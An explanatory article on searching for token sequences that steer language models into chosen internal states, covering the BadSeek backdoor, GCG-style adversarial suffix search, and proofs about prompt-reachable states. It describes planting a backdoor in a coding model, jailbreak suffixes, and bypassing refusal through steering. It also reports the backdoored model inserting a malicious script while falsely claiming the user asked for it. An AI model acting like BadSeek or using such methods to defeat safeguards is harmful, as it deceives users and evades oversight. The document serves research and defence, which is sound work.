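# Token sequences that steer a language model into a chosen internal state, and whether most open models have them

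## Prompts, internal states and the conjecture

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. It converts the text into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next piece. The numbers it computes at each layer, for each position in the text, are its internal states. Automated search can find short strings, often meaningless to people, that change those states and the model's output when added to a prompt. Such a string is an *optimised sequence*. In 2025 a reader of a blog post about tampered models bet that most models with downloadable weights have optimised sequences that put them in the state malicious instructions would produce. Whether the reader was right depends a good deal on what counts as being in that state.

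### From text to internal states

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or single bytes. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, one of which the blog post used, rely on byte-level byte-pair encoding, which starts from individual bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives a vocabulary of 151,643 regular tokens. Additional special tokens mark structure, such as the end of a text.

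Each token has an *embedding*, a vector (a list of numbers) that the model learned in training. In the seven-billion-parameter version of the Qwen coding model, as Hui, Yang and colleagues report in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), the vector at each position holds 3,584 numbers and passes through 28 layers. This running vector is the *residual stream*. Every layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

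hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l. Attn is attention, which moves information between token positions. MLP is a small network that works on each position separately, and its input h′ₗ is the stream with the attention output added. Since every step is an addition, the state after any layer equals the embedding plus all the updates so far. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into scores for the next token.

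In these models, an attention head at a given position draws only on that position and earlier ones, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes. Tokens added to the end of a prompt therefore leave the states at all earlier positions unchanged. They can change only what the model computes at their own positions and later ones, including the positions where it writes its answer.

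Anyone with the weights can inspect all of this. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a standard software library, describes an option that returns the embeddings and the output of every layer. For the Qwen coding model, that is 29 vectors per token, or 103,936 numbers. The weights also give access to gradients, which measure how much a chosen internal number would shift under a small change to the input. Many searches for optimised sequences use gradients as a guide. Someone who can read all these numbers may still not understand them. A commenter under Schneier's *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025) objected to calling such models "open source", arguing that weights resemble machine code more than source code.

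The number of prompts of any given length is finite, while internal states lie in a continuous space. For example, there are about 10¹⁰³ sequences of twenty regular Qwen tokens. Even counting prompts of every length, almost all (in the mathematical sense) points in the state space correspond to no text. A state is *prompt-reachable* if some real token sequence produces it.

### Directions, features and steering

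Searching for a sequence that produces a given state requires a way to specify that state. The simplest way relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If φ is a unit vector in that direction, the projection φᵀh measures how strongly the concept is present in the state h. Adding a positive multiple of φ to h should strengthen the concept in what the model writes.

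Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* is a harmless example. In May 2024 the company reported a combination of neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when the Golden Gate Bridge came up. It had found this feature with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second, much simpler network trained on the first one's activations. An encoder turns the state h into a longer list z in which nearly all entries are zero, and a decoder D rebuilds h from that list. The standard version is trained to minimise ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises many or large non-zero entries. Each entry of z is an *SAE latent*, to which the decoder assigns a direction. For a day Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the model with the bridge latent turned up, and its answers on unrelated subjects mentioned the bridge. Changing the activations while the model runs,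 without changing the prompt, is called *steering*.

An optimised sequence changes only the prompt. Suppose a user types "Suggest a walk for Sunday". The software wraps this sentence in a *chat template*, a fixed set of special tokens that separa model's standing instructions (the *system prompt*) from the user's text and mark where the model's reply begins. A *suffix* is an optimised sequence placed directly after the user's text and before the marker that opens the reply. Ordinary words placed there, such as "near the Golden Gate Bridge", would raise the bridge latent because they name the bridge. An optimised suffix might raise it just as far with tokens unrelated to bridges or San Francisco.

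Barez and colleagues warn that many SAE latents may be illusory or play no causal part in the output, so a high value on a latent is weaker evidence than it looks. They also treat the linear picture as an approximation that holds in some settings. In their example, researchers have found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests, but the model may also represent refusal at other layers or in curved structures that no single direction captures.

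### Shankar's altered layer and a reader's bet

Shrivu Shankar (2025), in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, wanted to show that running a model on trusted hardware with trusted software does not make it safe. Shankar retrained only the first decoder layer of the Qwen coding model described above. The resulting model, BadSeek, was meant to behave like the original except under certain system prompts. Under those prompts, it acted as though it had been given an extra instruction, such as to insert a script from Shankar's web domain into any web page it wrote, or to classify every email from that domain as safe.

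Shankar compares a model to a game of telephone, in which each layer passes a reworked phrase to the next. Shankar's method made the first layer mishear. Shankar wrote pairs of system prompts, one innocent and one malicious, containing the hidden instruction, and recorded the states that the original first layer produced from the malicious prompt. Training then adjusted that layer, leaving the other 27 unchanged, until the innocent prompt produced those states too. *Backdoored Model*, the download page for BadSeek, shows that the pairs covered roles from email screening to database administration. Training took fewer than a hundred such examples and half an hour on one graphics card, and it needed no samples of malicious output. The notes to the code, *LLM Backdoor* (2025), posted under Shankar's user name, sshh12, describe the altered layer as one that can "lie" about its input.

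BadSeek is a demonstration with no measured success rate. When Shankar presented it on the forum Hacker News, in the thread *Show HN* (2025), one person ran the model with a prompt from the post and got clean code. Another asked for a simple login form and got the planted script, with a note from the model that the script was there "as per your requirement", though the person had stated no such requirement. The note fits the mechanism well, since the untouched layers processed the altered state as they would a real instruction.

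If later layers act on such a state whatever its origin, it may be possible to induce it without changing the weights. In a comment under the post, a reader suggested going "back a level" to look for other tokens that lead to the same state when added to a prompt. The reader conjectured that "random and arbitrary token sequences can be found for most open models", and that these would lead the model to encode "evil" instructions. The reader also worried that a model can't reliably judge whether a prompt is malicious if the prompt has already put it in a malicious state.

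Shankar answered that this would be interesting "but also a very different exploit". BadSeek suits an attacker who supplies the weights but has no control over the prompts, because the victim can run the model offline, on their own code, and still receive the planted script. The reader's version suits an attacker who had no part in making the model but can get text into its prompt. Shankar thought it would be fascinating to try on existing open models, as a very "deep" form of prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model processes). Neither reported trying it.

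The bet needs to be made more precise before anyone can test it. Shankar's target states came from real prompts, so the malicious instruction in plain words already reaches them. Only sequences that do not simply spell out that instruction are of interest. "Random" must mean that a sequence looks random, not that it was drawn at random, because the reader speaks of sequences that "can be found", which implies a search. "Most open models" is a claim about a population of models, so the bet would hold if each model had its own string, even if that string failed on other models.

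BadSeek's altered states are at the positions of the system prompt, at the start of the text. A suffix comes later, so it cannot change the states there. At best, it could produce states at its own positions that have a similar effect on the answer.

### Four meanings of reaching a state

The phrase "the desired decoder state" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

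In an *exact match*, every number agrees at the chosen layer and positions. If that holds at all positions, everything the model computes afterwards is identical too, because the later layers depend only on those numbers. An exact match is probably unattainable. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) concludes that different prompts lead to different internal states, so a second sequence could not exactly reproduce the state of a malicious prompt. For states made by steering, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) concludes that the probability of any real prompt producing one exactly is zero. The conjecture is therefore probably false if it requires an exact match, though few people who worry about attacks would care about a difference in the last digit.

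In a *near match*, the two states only have to be close by some measure of distance. BadSeek is an example, because its training reduced the distance to the target states without guaranteeing that it would reach zero, and the result was close enough to change what the model wrote. There is no general threshold for how close is close enough. If a state vector has length 100 and no component along the bridge direction, adding 10 units along that direction leaves the cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors at about 0.995, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. By that measure the two states are almost the same, yet only one contains the bridge. A claim of a near match therefore needs a comparison, such as the distance between the states of two paraphrases, or a check that the later layers respond in the same way.

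A sequence achieves a *feature match* if it drives a single quantity, either the projection on one direction or the value of one SAE latent, to the desired level. This is the easiest target to specify. In the Qwen coding model, it fixes one dimension of the state and leaves the other 3,583 free, so the bridge latent could be high while the rest of the vector is unlike anything ordinary text produces. The caveats about SAE latents all apply here.

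Finally, a *behavioural match* compares only the model's outputs. Most research on attacks reports this kind of result, usually as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the response the attacker wanted. Different internal processes can produce the same response. For example, a suffix that weakens refusal and one that encodes a malicious instruction might both produce the same harmful answer, but only the second would fit the reader's description.

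An exact match at all positions implies the other three, but the reverse is not true. In particular, a high success rate does not show what internal state the model is in. The reader's wording describes something like a near match, or at least a high value on whatever feature carries the "evil" instruction. The worry about defences would be justified even if only the behaviour appeared, provided the same sequence also impaired the model's judgement of the prompt.

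### Planted behaviour and behaviour nobody intended

People sometimes describe such sequences as triggering behaviour "embedded" in a model, a word that covers two situations. In the first, somebody put the behaviour there. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor as a rule that an attacker implants in a model so that it produces the attacker's chosen output when a *trigger* is present and otherwise behaves as before. BadSeek fits this description, with certain system prompts as the trigger. Triggering the embedded behaviour then means finding the attacker's trigger or another input that sets off the same rule. A researcher who planted the rule knows the trigger and can check a search's results against it.

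In the other situation, nobody deliberately hid a trigger in the model. A model trained on large amounts of text can write malicious code or play a villain because its data included such material, and later training makes it less likely to do so without removing the ability. An optimised sequence may bring out this behaviour. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) uses the term *natural backdoors* for trigger-like weaknesses that arise by accident from harmless training data. Because there is no original trigger to recover, a search succeeds if it finds any sequence that produces the chosen state or behaviour, and many unrelated sequences might do so.

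Planted and unplanted behaviours can look much alike inside a model. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to switch output language when they see a planted trigger. They compared the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in the ordinary choice of language. Three to six heads appeared on both lists, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 when shared heads are divided by all heads on either list. The trigger therefore worked partly through heads the model already used to choose a language. Shankar points out that outputs can be ambiguous too, since it is hard to tell whether exploitable text from a model is an accidental error or a deliberate attack.

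The bet concerns models that nobody has tampered with. The same reader also asserted that open models "definitely" contain planted behaviour, and cited work in which Anthropic had fine-tuned a model to misbehave on cue. That work shows that planting is possible, but it is not evidence that anyone has done it to a released open model. Finding a string that makes such a model misbehave would not be evidence of planting either, because an unintended disposition could produce the same result.

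## How a token sequence is searched for

Even at twenty tokens, there are far too many sequences to try one by one, so a search needs a way to improve a poor sequence. This is easy with images, because the brightness of a pixel is a number and raising it slightly gives another valid image. A program can compute the gradient of an *objective*, a number that measures how close the image comes to the desired effect, and then shift every pixel a little in the direction that improves it. Text cannot be shifted a little, because token 5,000 in a vocabulary is not slightly more of anything than token 4,999, and nothing lies between them. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, give this as the reason attack methods from computer vision do not carry over directly to text.

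### Soft tokens

Embeddings, unlike tokens, are continuous. A *soft token* is an arbitrary vector used in place of a token's embedding, and it need not match the embedding of any real token. Gradient descent can adjust soft tokens much as it adjusts pixels. The difficulty is turning the result into a text prompt, which can contain only real tokens.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, reports this problem on a harmless task, making a model answer English prompts in German. At the weaker of two target strengths, soft tokens made two small models answer in German for 97% and 93% of prompts. When Akar replaced each soft token with the vocabulary token whose embedding was most similar, the resulting text produced no German answers.

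A good point in embedding space may have no good token near it. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) describes the risk that gradient descent settles on a minimum where there are no tokens. PEZ, one of the methods it compares, reduces this risk by computing each gradient at the nearest real tokens, but it still applies the resulting step to the continuous embeddings. Most of the methods that matter for the reader's bet work with real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to find candidates to try.

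### The gradient of a swap

To get a gradient for real tokens, these methods write each token as a *one-hot vector*, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, all of them zero except for a 1 at the token's own place. Let x be the one-hot vector at some position, and let E be the embedding table, with one row per token. A model normally looks up the token's row in E. Multiplying x by E gives the same row but, unlike the look-up, has a gradient, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) explain in *ADAPT*.

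The entries of x can now vary smoothly on paper, as if a position could hold mostly one token and a little of another. No real text corresponds to such a mixture. Still, the slope towards each token suggests what a complete swap would do. If e = xE is the embedding at that position and F is the objective, the slope for token b is

∂F/∂x_b = E_b · ∂F/∂e

and the estimated effect of replacing token a with token b is

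F(b) − F(a) ≈ ∂F/∂x_b − ∂F/∂x_a = (E_b − E_a) · ∂F/∂e

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, a straight line drawn through the current point. With Qwen's vocabulary, there are about three million ways to swap one token in a twenty-token sequence, and testing them all would take as many runs of the model. The approximation gives an estimate for every swap from one forward pass (an ordinary run) and one backward pass (which computes the gradients).

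### One swap by hand

Cardoso and colleagues describe an SAE latent in Google's Gemma 2 2B model that is active on text about magnets and their properties. Suppose the aim is to raise such a latent with a two-word sequence, currently "iron spoon", by changing the second word. The vocabulary has only four words, and each embedding consists of two numbers, u and v. All the numbers in this example are invented. With the first word fixed, let the latent's value be

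f = 2 + 2u + 3v − v²

"Spoon" has the embedding (0, 0), so f starts at 2. The slope there is 2 in the u direction and 3 in the v direction, so a word's entry in the one-hot gradient is 2u + 3v. The entry for "spoon" is 0, so each word's entry is also the predicted change in f when that word replaces "spoon".

| Second word | Embedding (u, v) | Predicted change | Predicted value | Actual value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
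| spoon | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| cheese | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| compass | (1, 1) | +5 | 7 | 6 |
| iron | (0, 3) | +9 | 11 | 2 |

The gradient ranks "iron" first, but "iron iron" leaves the latent unchanged because the −v² term, which hardly matters close to "spoon", cancels the entire gain by the time v reaches 3. Moving toward "iron" does raise the latent at first, to 4.25 at the halfway point, but no word has that embedding. A search that picks the top-ranked word therefore gains nothing. Running the model on each of the top two words gives their actual values, 2 and 6, so a search that does this keeps "compass".

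*GlitchMiner* (2024), a paper on finding tokens that models mishandle, traces errors in such estimates to the same cause. A Taylor approximation is most accurate near its starting point, and a replacement token may be far from that point. In the example, "iron" is the word farthest from "spoon". Cardoso and colleagues measured the ranking in a real model and found it noisy there too. Testing the shortlist catches words that the gradient overrates, but not good words that the gradient ranks too low to reach the shortlist.

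### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) applied this estimate to single characters. It attacked a classifier that read news articles character by character and sorted them into four topics. Changing one letter could move a story from world news to science. To change several characters, the method kept several promising combinations of changes at once and added up the estimated gains along each. By changing at most a tenth of the characters, it misled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when success required the classifier to be 90% confident in its wrong answer.

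Wallace and colleagues looked for one short sequence that would work on any input. They averaged the objective, and hence the gradient, over a batch of texts:

minimise over s: E_t [ L(y, model(s; t)) ]

Here s is the sequence, t is a text from the dataset, y is the output the searcher wants, and L is the loss, where lower is better. The resulting sequences are called "universal adversarial triggers", but they differ from backdoor triggers because nobody had planted anything in these models.

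Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) next used token search for a purpose other than attack. In *AutoPrompt*, they wanted to find out what fill-in-the-blank language models already knew, without depending on a person's skill at writing prompts. For one position in the prompt, their method shortlists the tokens with the best estimates, runs the model on each, and keeps the token that does best. On a standard test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, RoBERTa reached 91% accuracy with the resulting prompts, against 85% with a prompt the team wrote by hand. The best prompt consisted mostly of unrelated words.

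*Greedy Coordinate Gradient* (GCG), which *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced, is the method that most later work uses or modifies. Its original purpose was to find suffixes that make a chat model begin its reply with agreement. One round goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the current sequence and compute the gradient for every token of the vocabulary at every position of the sequence.
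2. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the most promising gradients.
3. Draw a random batch of swaps from all the shortlists, each changing a single token, and run the model to get the exact loss for each one.
4. Make the swap with the lowest loss, and start again.

AutoPrompt chooses one position before testing any token swaps, whereas GCG compares swaps at many positions and keeps the best. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* calls this a "seemingly minor change" and reports that GCG substantially outperforms AutoPrompt. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes GCG as one of a line of algorithms that swap tokens but differ in how they choose which to swap and in what order. Researchers have since used AI agents to devise more of these algorithms.

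### Choosing the objective

These steps are the same whatever the objective measures. Wallace and colleagues called the loss function the only task-specific part of their search, and this is also true of GCG. The same procedure can therefore search for a behavioural match, a feature match or a near match, depending on the loss function.

For a behavioural match, the objective is the probability of a chosen output. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the desired opening, the loss is

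L(s) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | prompt, s, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

which falls as the opening becomes more likely. When Akar tested ordinary GCG on the German task, for example, the desired opening was the German for "Here is my answer in German:".

For a feature match, the objective to maximize is the value of an SAE latent or the projection on a direction.

For a near match, it is a distance from stored activations. Akar first ran the plain prompt, added a steering vector for "answer in German" at several layers, and recorded the resulting states. The search then looked for a suffix that would bring about similar states without any steering:

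L(s) = Σₗ Σₚ ‖aₗ,ₚ(s) − tₗ,ₚ‖²

Here aₗ,ₚ(s) is the state at layer l and position p when the suffix s is present, and tₗ,ₚ is the stored target. The positions are those of the chat-template tokens between the user's text and the reply. These tokens come after the suffix and are the same for every prompt. An exact match almost certainly can't be achieved, so the search can only make the loss small.

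Researchers also use the same search for purposes unrelated to attacks. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) used GCG to find pairs of tokens whose internal representations had a chosen degree of similarity. The search held the first token fixed and replaced the second until the cosine similarity fell within the desired range.

A gradient search requires an objective that responds smoothly to the one-hot vectors. "The model wrote insecure code" is a yes-or-no verdict on finished text and has no useful gradient, so the search has to optimise a measurable stand-in. A stand-in can mislead, as Williams and colleagues found when they tried to recover the prompts behind AI-generated images. Their objective was a similarity score from CLIP, a model that compares images with text. The optimisers raised the score effectively, but captions from a captioning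 model, which did no such search, often led to new images closer to the originals than the optimised prompts did.

### A penalty for gibberish

Sequences that a search optimises for a feature alone usually come out as gibberish, because fluent language makes up a tiny part of all possible token sequences. To find more readable ones, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added a penalty. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), looks for the sequence t that maximises

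L_λ(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ⁻¹ H(m(t≤ᵢ), tᵢ₊₁)

The first term is the feature's value. In the second, m(t≤ᵢ) is a language model's prediction after the first i tokens, and H is the cross-entropy, which is large when the token that follows is improbable. Dividing the sum by n, the number of tokens, gives the average improbability of the text.

The weight λ sets how much feature value the search will trade for more fluent text. In the magnet example, if "iron spoon" has a value of 2 and an average cross-entropy of 3, and "iron compass" has a value of 6 and an average cross-entropy of 5 (again invented numbers), their scores are 2 − 3λ and 6 − 5λ. These are equal at λ = 2, so the search selects "iron compass" when λ is below 2 and "iron spoon" when it is above 2.

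Because the best weight λ varies from one feature to another, EPO keeps a population of sequences and selects each for a different λ. This produces sequences ranging from fluent text with a modest effect to gibberish with a strong one. GCG corresponds to a population of one with λ = 0. In one test, Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that would make the model predict "dog" as the next word, excluding prompts that contained the word. They reported fluency as perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy. With the most fluent prompt, which had a perplexity of 72, "dog" trailed the most likely alternative by 1.58 points in the model's scores. With the least fluent, which had a perplexity of about 18,800, "dog" led by 4.62 points. Ordinary text of the same length has an average cross-entropy of 3.7, or a perplexity of about 40.

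A low cross-entropy does not always mean good prose. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), who introduced the *ContextBench* tests for methods of this kind, warn that very low values often come from repeating the same word.

### Searching without gradients

A gradient-based search uses the gradient only to pick candidates, so a search can also pick them at random. Classical random search samples points close to the current one. This fails for text because, as Williams and colleagues explain, a point near a token's embedding usually rounds back to the same token. Their version instead draws random replacement tokens and accepts the best single swap.

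*On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (2026) uses an even simpler form, which goes through the positions in order. At each position, it tries a batch of tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary and accepts the best one only if it improves the objective. The search is deliberately crude, so if it finds a sequence that produces a harmful behaviour, that behaviour must be easy to reach without a clever algorithm. Random search is therefore also a useful baseline for the reader's bet, which is partly about how common these sequences are.

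*Beam search* builds a sequence from left to right. Cardoso and colleagues describe BEAST, which keeps a fixed number of partial sequences, called the beam. At each step it extends each sequence with several possible next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, then keeps the best results as the new beam. A single forward pass both scores a candidate and supplies the predictions for extending it.

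Plain beam search is limited because it never revises earlier words. Suppose the searcher reads the magnet latent at the last position, and the latent responds only to the word "magnet". Each new word takes over the last position, so the search has to keep appending "magnet" and never improves the words before it. Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, starts with a beam search that can also insert tokens in the middle, then switches to swapping tokens.

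A search that doesn't use gradients may still need access to the model's internals. If the objective is a feature or a stored activation, the searcher has to read the model's internal states for every candidate sequence. The output probabilities are enough for an output objective.

### Getting stuck

All these searches can end at a *local minimum*, a sequence that no single permitted change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. (The name assumes a loss, where lower is better. In the invented scores below, higher is better.) Thompson and colleagues point to words that consist of two tokens. Suppose the tokenizer splits "magnet" into "mag" and "net", and the current text is "old shoe", with a combined score for feature and fluency of 3. Replacing the first token gives "mag shoe", which scores 1 because it is less fluent and says nothing about magnets. Replacing the second gives "old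 net", which scores 2. "Magnet" would score 8, but a search that changes one token at a time and accepts only improvements can't reach it. Graham and colleagues describe the same problem, in which only a coordinated change of several tokens leads to a sequence that is both fluent and effective.

Results vary widely between runs. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO sixty times, each from a different random start, on a neuron in Pythia-12B that responds strongly to phrases such as "for example". The neuron's highest value in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. The starting text explains only part of this variation, because GCG also makes random choices during the search. When Cardoso and colleagues restarted GCG from identical prompts, the final values typically differed by about a fifth of the highest value that the latent reaches on ordinary text.

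Thompson and colleagues therefore periodically restart their search from a single surviving candidate. ADAPT develops several groups of sequences separately, so that one early success does not displace the others. Graham and colleagues occasionally have another language model rewrite the current candidates, which changes many tokens at once. A successful search shows that a suitable sequence exists for that model and objective, but a failed search is only weak evidence that none exists, because none of these measures guarantees finding the best sequence.

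Some objectives give a search no gradient to follow. In common designs, an SAE latent is exactly zero until its input passes a threshold. If the current sequence puts that input far below the threshold, every small change leaves the latent at zero, so the gradient is zero for every token. Cardoso and colleagues compare the search for a latent that responds to a single vocabulary token to looking for a needle in a haystack.

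Passwords are harder still to find. A model might change its behaviour only after a particular three-token phrase, with two correct tokens having no more effect than none. Qwen's vocabulary allows about 3.5 quadrillion such phrases, and every wrong one looks equally bad. If each correct token produced some visible improvement, a search could find the tokens one position at a time, in at most about 455,000 trials. Graham and colleagues attribute the failure of token-by-token search on multi-word passwords to this lack of partial reward.

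## Proofs about which internal states a prompt can reach

For some versions of the reader's bet, a proof can settle whether a sequence exists before anyone searches for it. A model can be treated as a function that takes a prompt and returns an internal state. This function is *injective* if different prompts always give different states, and *surjective* if every possible state comes from some prompt. The verdict on exact matches is based on two proofs. One shows that the function is injective, and the other shows that it is not surjective, because no prompt produces the states that steering does.

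### Different prompts give different states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that, for almost every setting of the weights, two different prompts lead to different states at the last token position. This holds despite two operations that might be expected to lose information about the prompt. Normalisation, the rescaling step inside each layer, gives essentially the same result for a vector and for twice that vector, and attention averages over many positions.

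Let r(s; θ) be the state at the last position when the prompt is s and the weights are θ. The proof first shows that r is *real-analytic* in θ, which means that near any point a power series describes it exactly. The model computes r by combining sums, products, exponentials and smooth activation functions. These are all real-analytic, and combining real-analytic functions gives another one.

Now take two different prompts, s and s′, and define

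h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide when h(θ) = 0. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which takes up no volume. Finding one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, switching off the layers leaves the last state as just an embedding plus a code for its position, and this sum can be given different values for the two prompts. If they differ only earlier, an attention head can be set to attend almost entirely to the first mismatched token and copy it to the last position. So weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, as they are before training, have probability zero of producing a collision.

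The probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of training steps. A step of gradient descent replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η is the step size. This can stretch or bend a region of weight space, but the proof shows that, apart from exceptions of measure zero, it cannot squash a region that has volume into one that has none, such as the collision set. Only finitely many prompts fit into a context window, so the result holds for all pairs of prompts at once.

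The same team looked for collisions in six models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and code, and compared about five billion pairs of last-position states. No pair was closer than 10⁻⁶, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. In a more demanding test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and none collided.

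The most similar states in this search came from five pairs of prompts that seemed to overlap in meaning. This is weak evidence against the reader's bet, which requires an apparently meaningless string to produce a state similar to an instruction's. The five pairs were ordinary texts, and strings chosen by an optimiser may behave differently.

### Recovering a prompt from its states

If every prompt has its own states, it should be possible to work backwards from the states to the prompt. SIPIT, an algorithm from the same paper, does this one token at a time. This works because the state at any position depends only on the tokens up to that position.

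Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the unknown prompt is "a b". SIPIT tries each token in the first position and compares the resulting state with the recorded one. Only a matches, so SIPIT keeps a and tries each token in the second position, where only b matches. A prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of size V takes at most T × V trials, whereas checking every prompt of that length would take Vᵀ.

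SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 twenty-token prompts exactly, including ten made of random tokens, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying the tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour per prompt. HardPrompts, a gradient-based search for approximate prompts, recovered none of them.

SIPIT needs the recorded state at every position of some layer. The last state alone identifies the prompt in principle, but the paper leaves efficient recovery from that state to future work. SIPIT still recovers the prompt if the error in each recorded state is less than half the smallest distance between the states of two candidate tokens.

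### What injectivity settles

The bet therefore fails if it requires an exact match, at least in exact arithmetic. But injectivity sets no minimum distance between states, so it does not rule out a near match. By the same theorem, the malicious instruction has different states with and without a full stop, yet a model may well obey both versions.

The theorem also has exceptions, such as a model built by hand to give two tokens the same embedding, so that swapping them changes nothing. Random initialisation followed by standard training produces a model with such collisions with probability zero.

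Rounding is a more practical exception. The proof treats weights and states as real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. If the Qwen coding model stores each of the 3,584 numbers in a state in 16 bits, a state has 57,344 bits. Specifying a token from its vocabulary takes about 17.2 bits. Above about 3,330 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible states, so some prompts must share exactly the same last-position state. This doesn't show how to find such prompts, or that any particular malicious prompt shares its state with another.

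Coarser rounding of the weights does not seem to bring the final states of ordinary prompts closer together. Storing the weights of three models in 4 or 8 bits increased the smallest distance between final states to between 1.5 and 5 times its full-precision value. SIPIT also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts on each of two 4-bit models.

### Steered states without a prompt

Unlike Shankar's target states, a steered state does not come from a real prompt, so it might not be prompt-reachable. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* extends the injectivity proof to this case. It defines steering as an addition at every position:

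r̃ᵢ = F(r̃₁ … r̃ᵢ₋₁, sᵢ; θ) + λv

Here r̃ᵢ is the steered state at position i. F computes a state from the earlier states and the current token sᵢ, v is the steering vector, and λ is its strength. Each steered state depends on earlier steered states, so the effects of steering build up along the text.

If v is drawn at random, a steered state has zero probability of equaling the state of any prompt at any position. The argument again shows that a squared distance, this time between a steered and an unsteered state, is not zero everywhere.

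Instead of choosing steering vectors at random, researchers usually run a model on two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtract the average state of one set from that of the other. The paper proves the same result for these vectors, assuming that the prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. The second assumption fails for chat models, because a chat template begins every prompt with the same tokens. The proof can probably be repaired, since tokens common to both sets tend to cancel in the subtraction.

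An adversary could choose v to make a steered state equal a real prompt's state at one position. The paper proves that the two sequences of states then differ at the next position with probability one.

### Tests with refusal and "evil" vectors

The team tested these claims on three small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, using ten prompts for each of two steering vectors. One was a refusal direction, and subtracting it makes a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise decline. The other was an "evil" persona vector, which the team added. When asked how to get ahead at work, the Llama model with this vector recommended sabotaging people who stood in the way.

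SIPIT recovered the prompts from the unsteered states, but given the steered states it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, because no token in the vocabulary came close to matching. The team then accepted the closest token at each position anyway. This usually rebuilt the original prompt, sometimes with small errors, even when the target was an "evil" state and the original prompt was a harmless question. The models answered the rebuilt prompts normally. The distance between a prompt's state and a steered state is evidently a poor guide to whether the prompt will produce the same behaviour.

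SIPIT is limited to prompts of the same length as the original. To test longer ones, the team placed up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request. Enough examples can get a model past refusal without any steering, as 32 to 64 did in Llama. But Llama's states at the test request and its answer were closest to the steered states with no examples, and moved further away as examples were added. In Qwen and Gemma, the distance hardly changed and did not fall.

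*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* takes this as a sign that examples and steering produce a similar result in different ways. The evidence is suggestive, but total distance includes every change that a long run of examples makes to a state, and many of those changes have nothing to do with refusal. The examples could have moved the state far along the refusal direction while also moving it in other directions.

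Other attempts to match the steered states failed too. Prefixes of one to fifteen soft tokens did not reproduce the steered answers. When the Llama model copied a steered answer word for word from its prompt, its states at those words still differed from the steered ones.

The team also compared steering with a simple text cue that makes a reply open as though the model had agreed to help. Across 572 harmful requests, the attack success rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 3.8% with no attack, 92.8% with the cue and 99.0% with steering. They repeated the test on a version that had undergone latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal states to provoke bad behaviour and teaches the model to resist. For that version, the attack success rate was 0% with the cue and 91% with steering.

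Steering clearly worked here, but one particular prompt did not. This doesn't show that every prompt would fail, since a model that resists one fixed cue may still be vulnerable to a suffix optimised against it. The scoring was also lenient. It checked for stock refusal phrases, so a reply without one could count as a success even if it was useless to an attacker.

### Missing almost every point

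An obvious objection to relying on these theorems is that prompts are *countable* (they can all be listed in order), so the states they produce miss almost every point of a continuous space, whatever the model does. States can miss almost every point and still come close to all of them. For example, a length chosen at random almost never falls exactly on a ruler's millimetre marks, but it is never more than half a millimetre from one.

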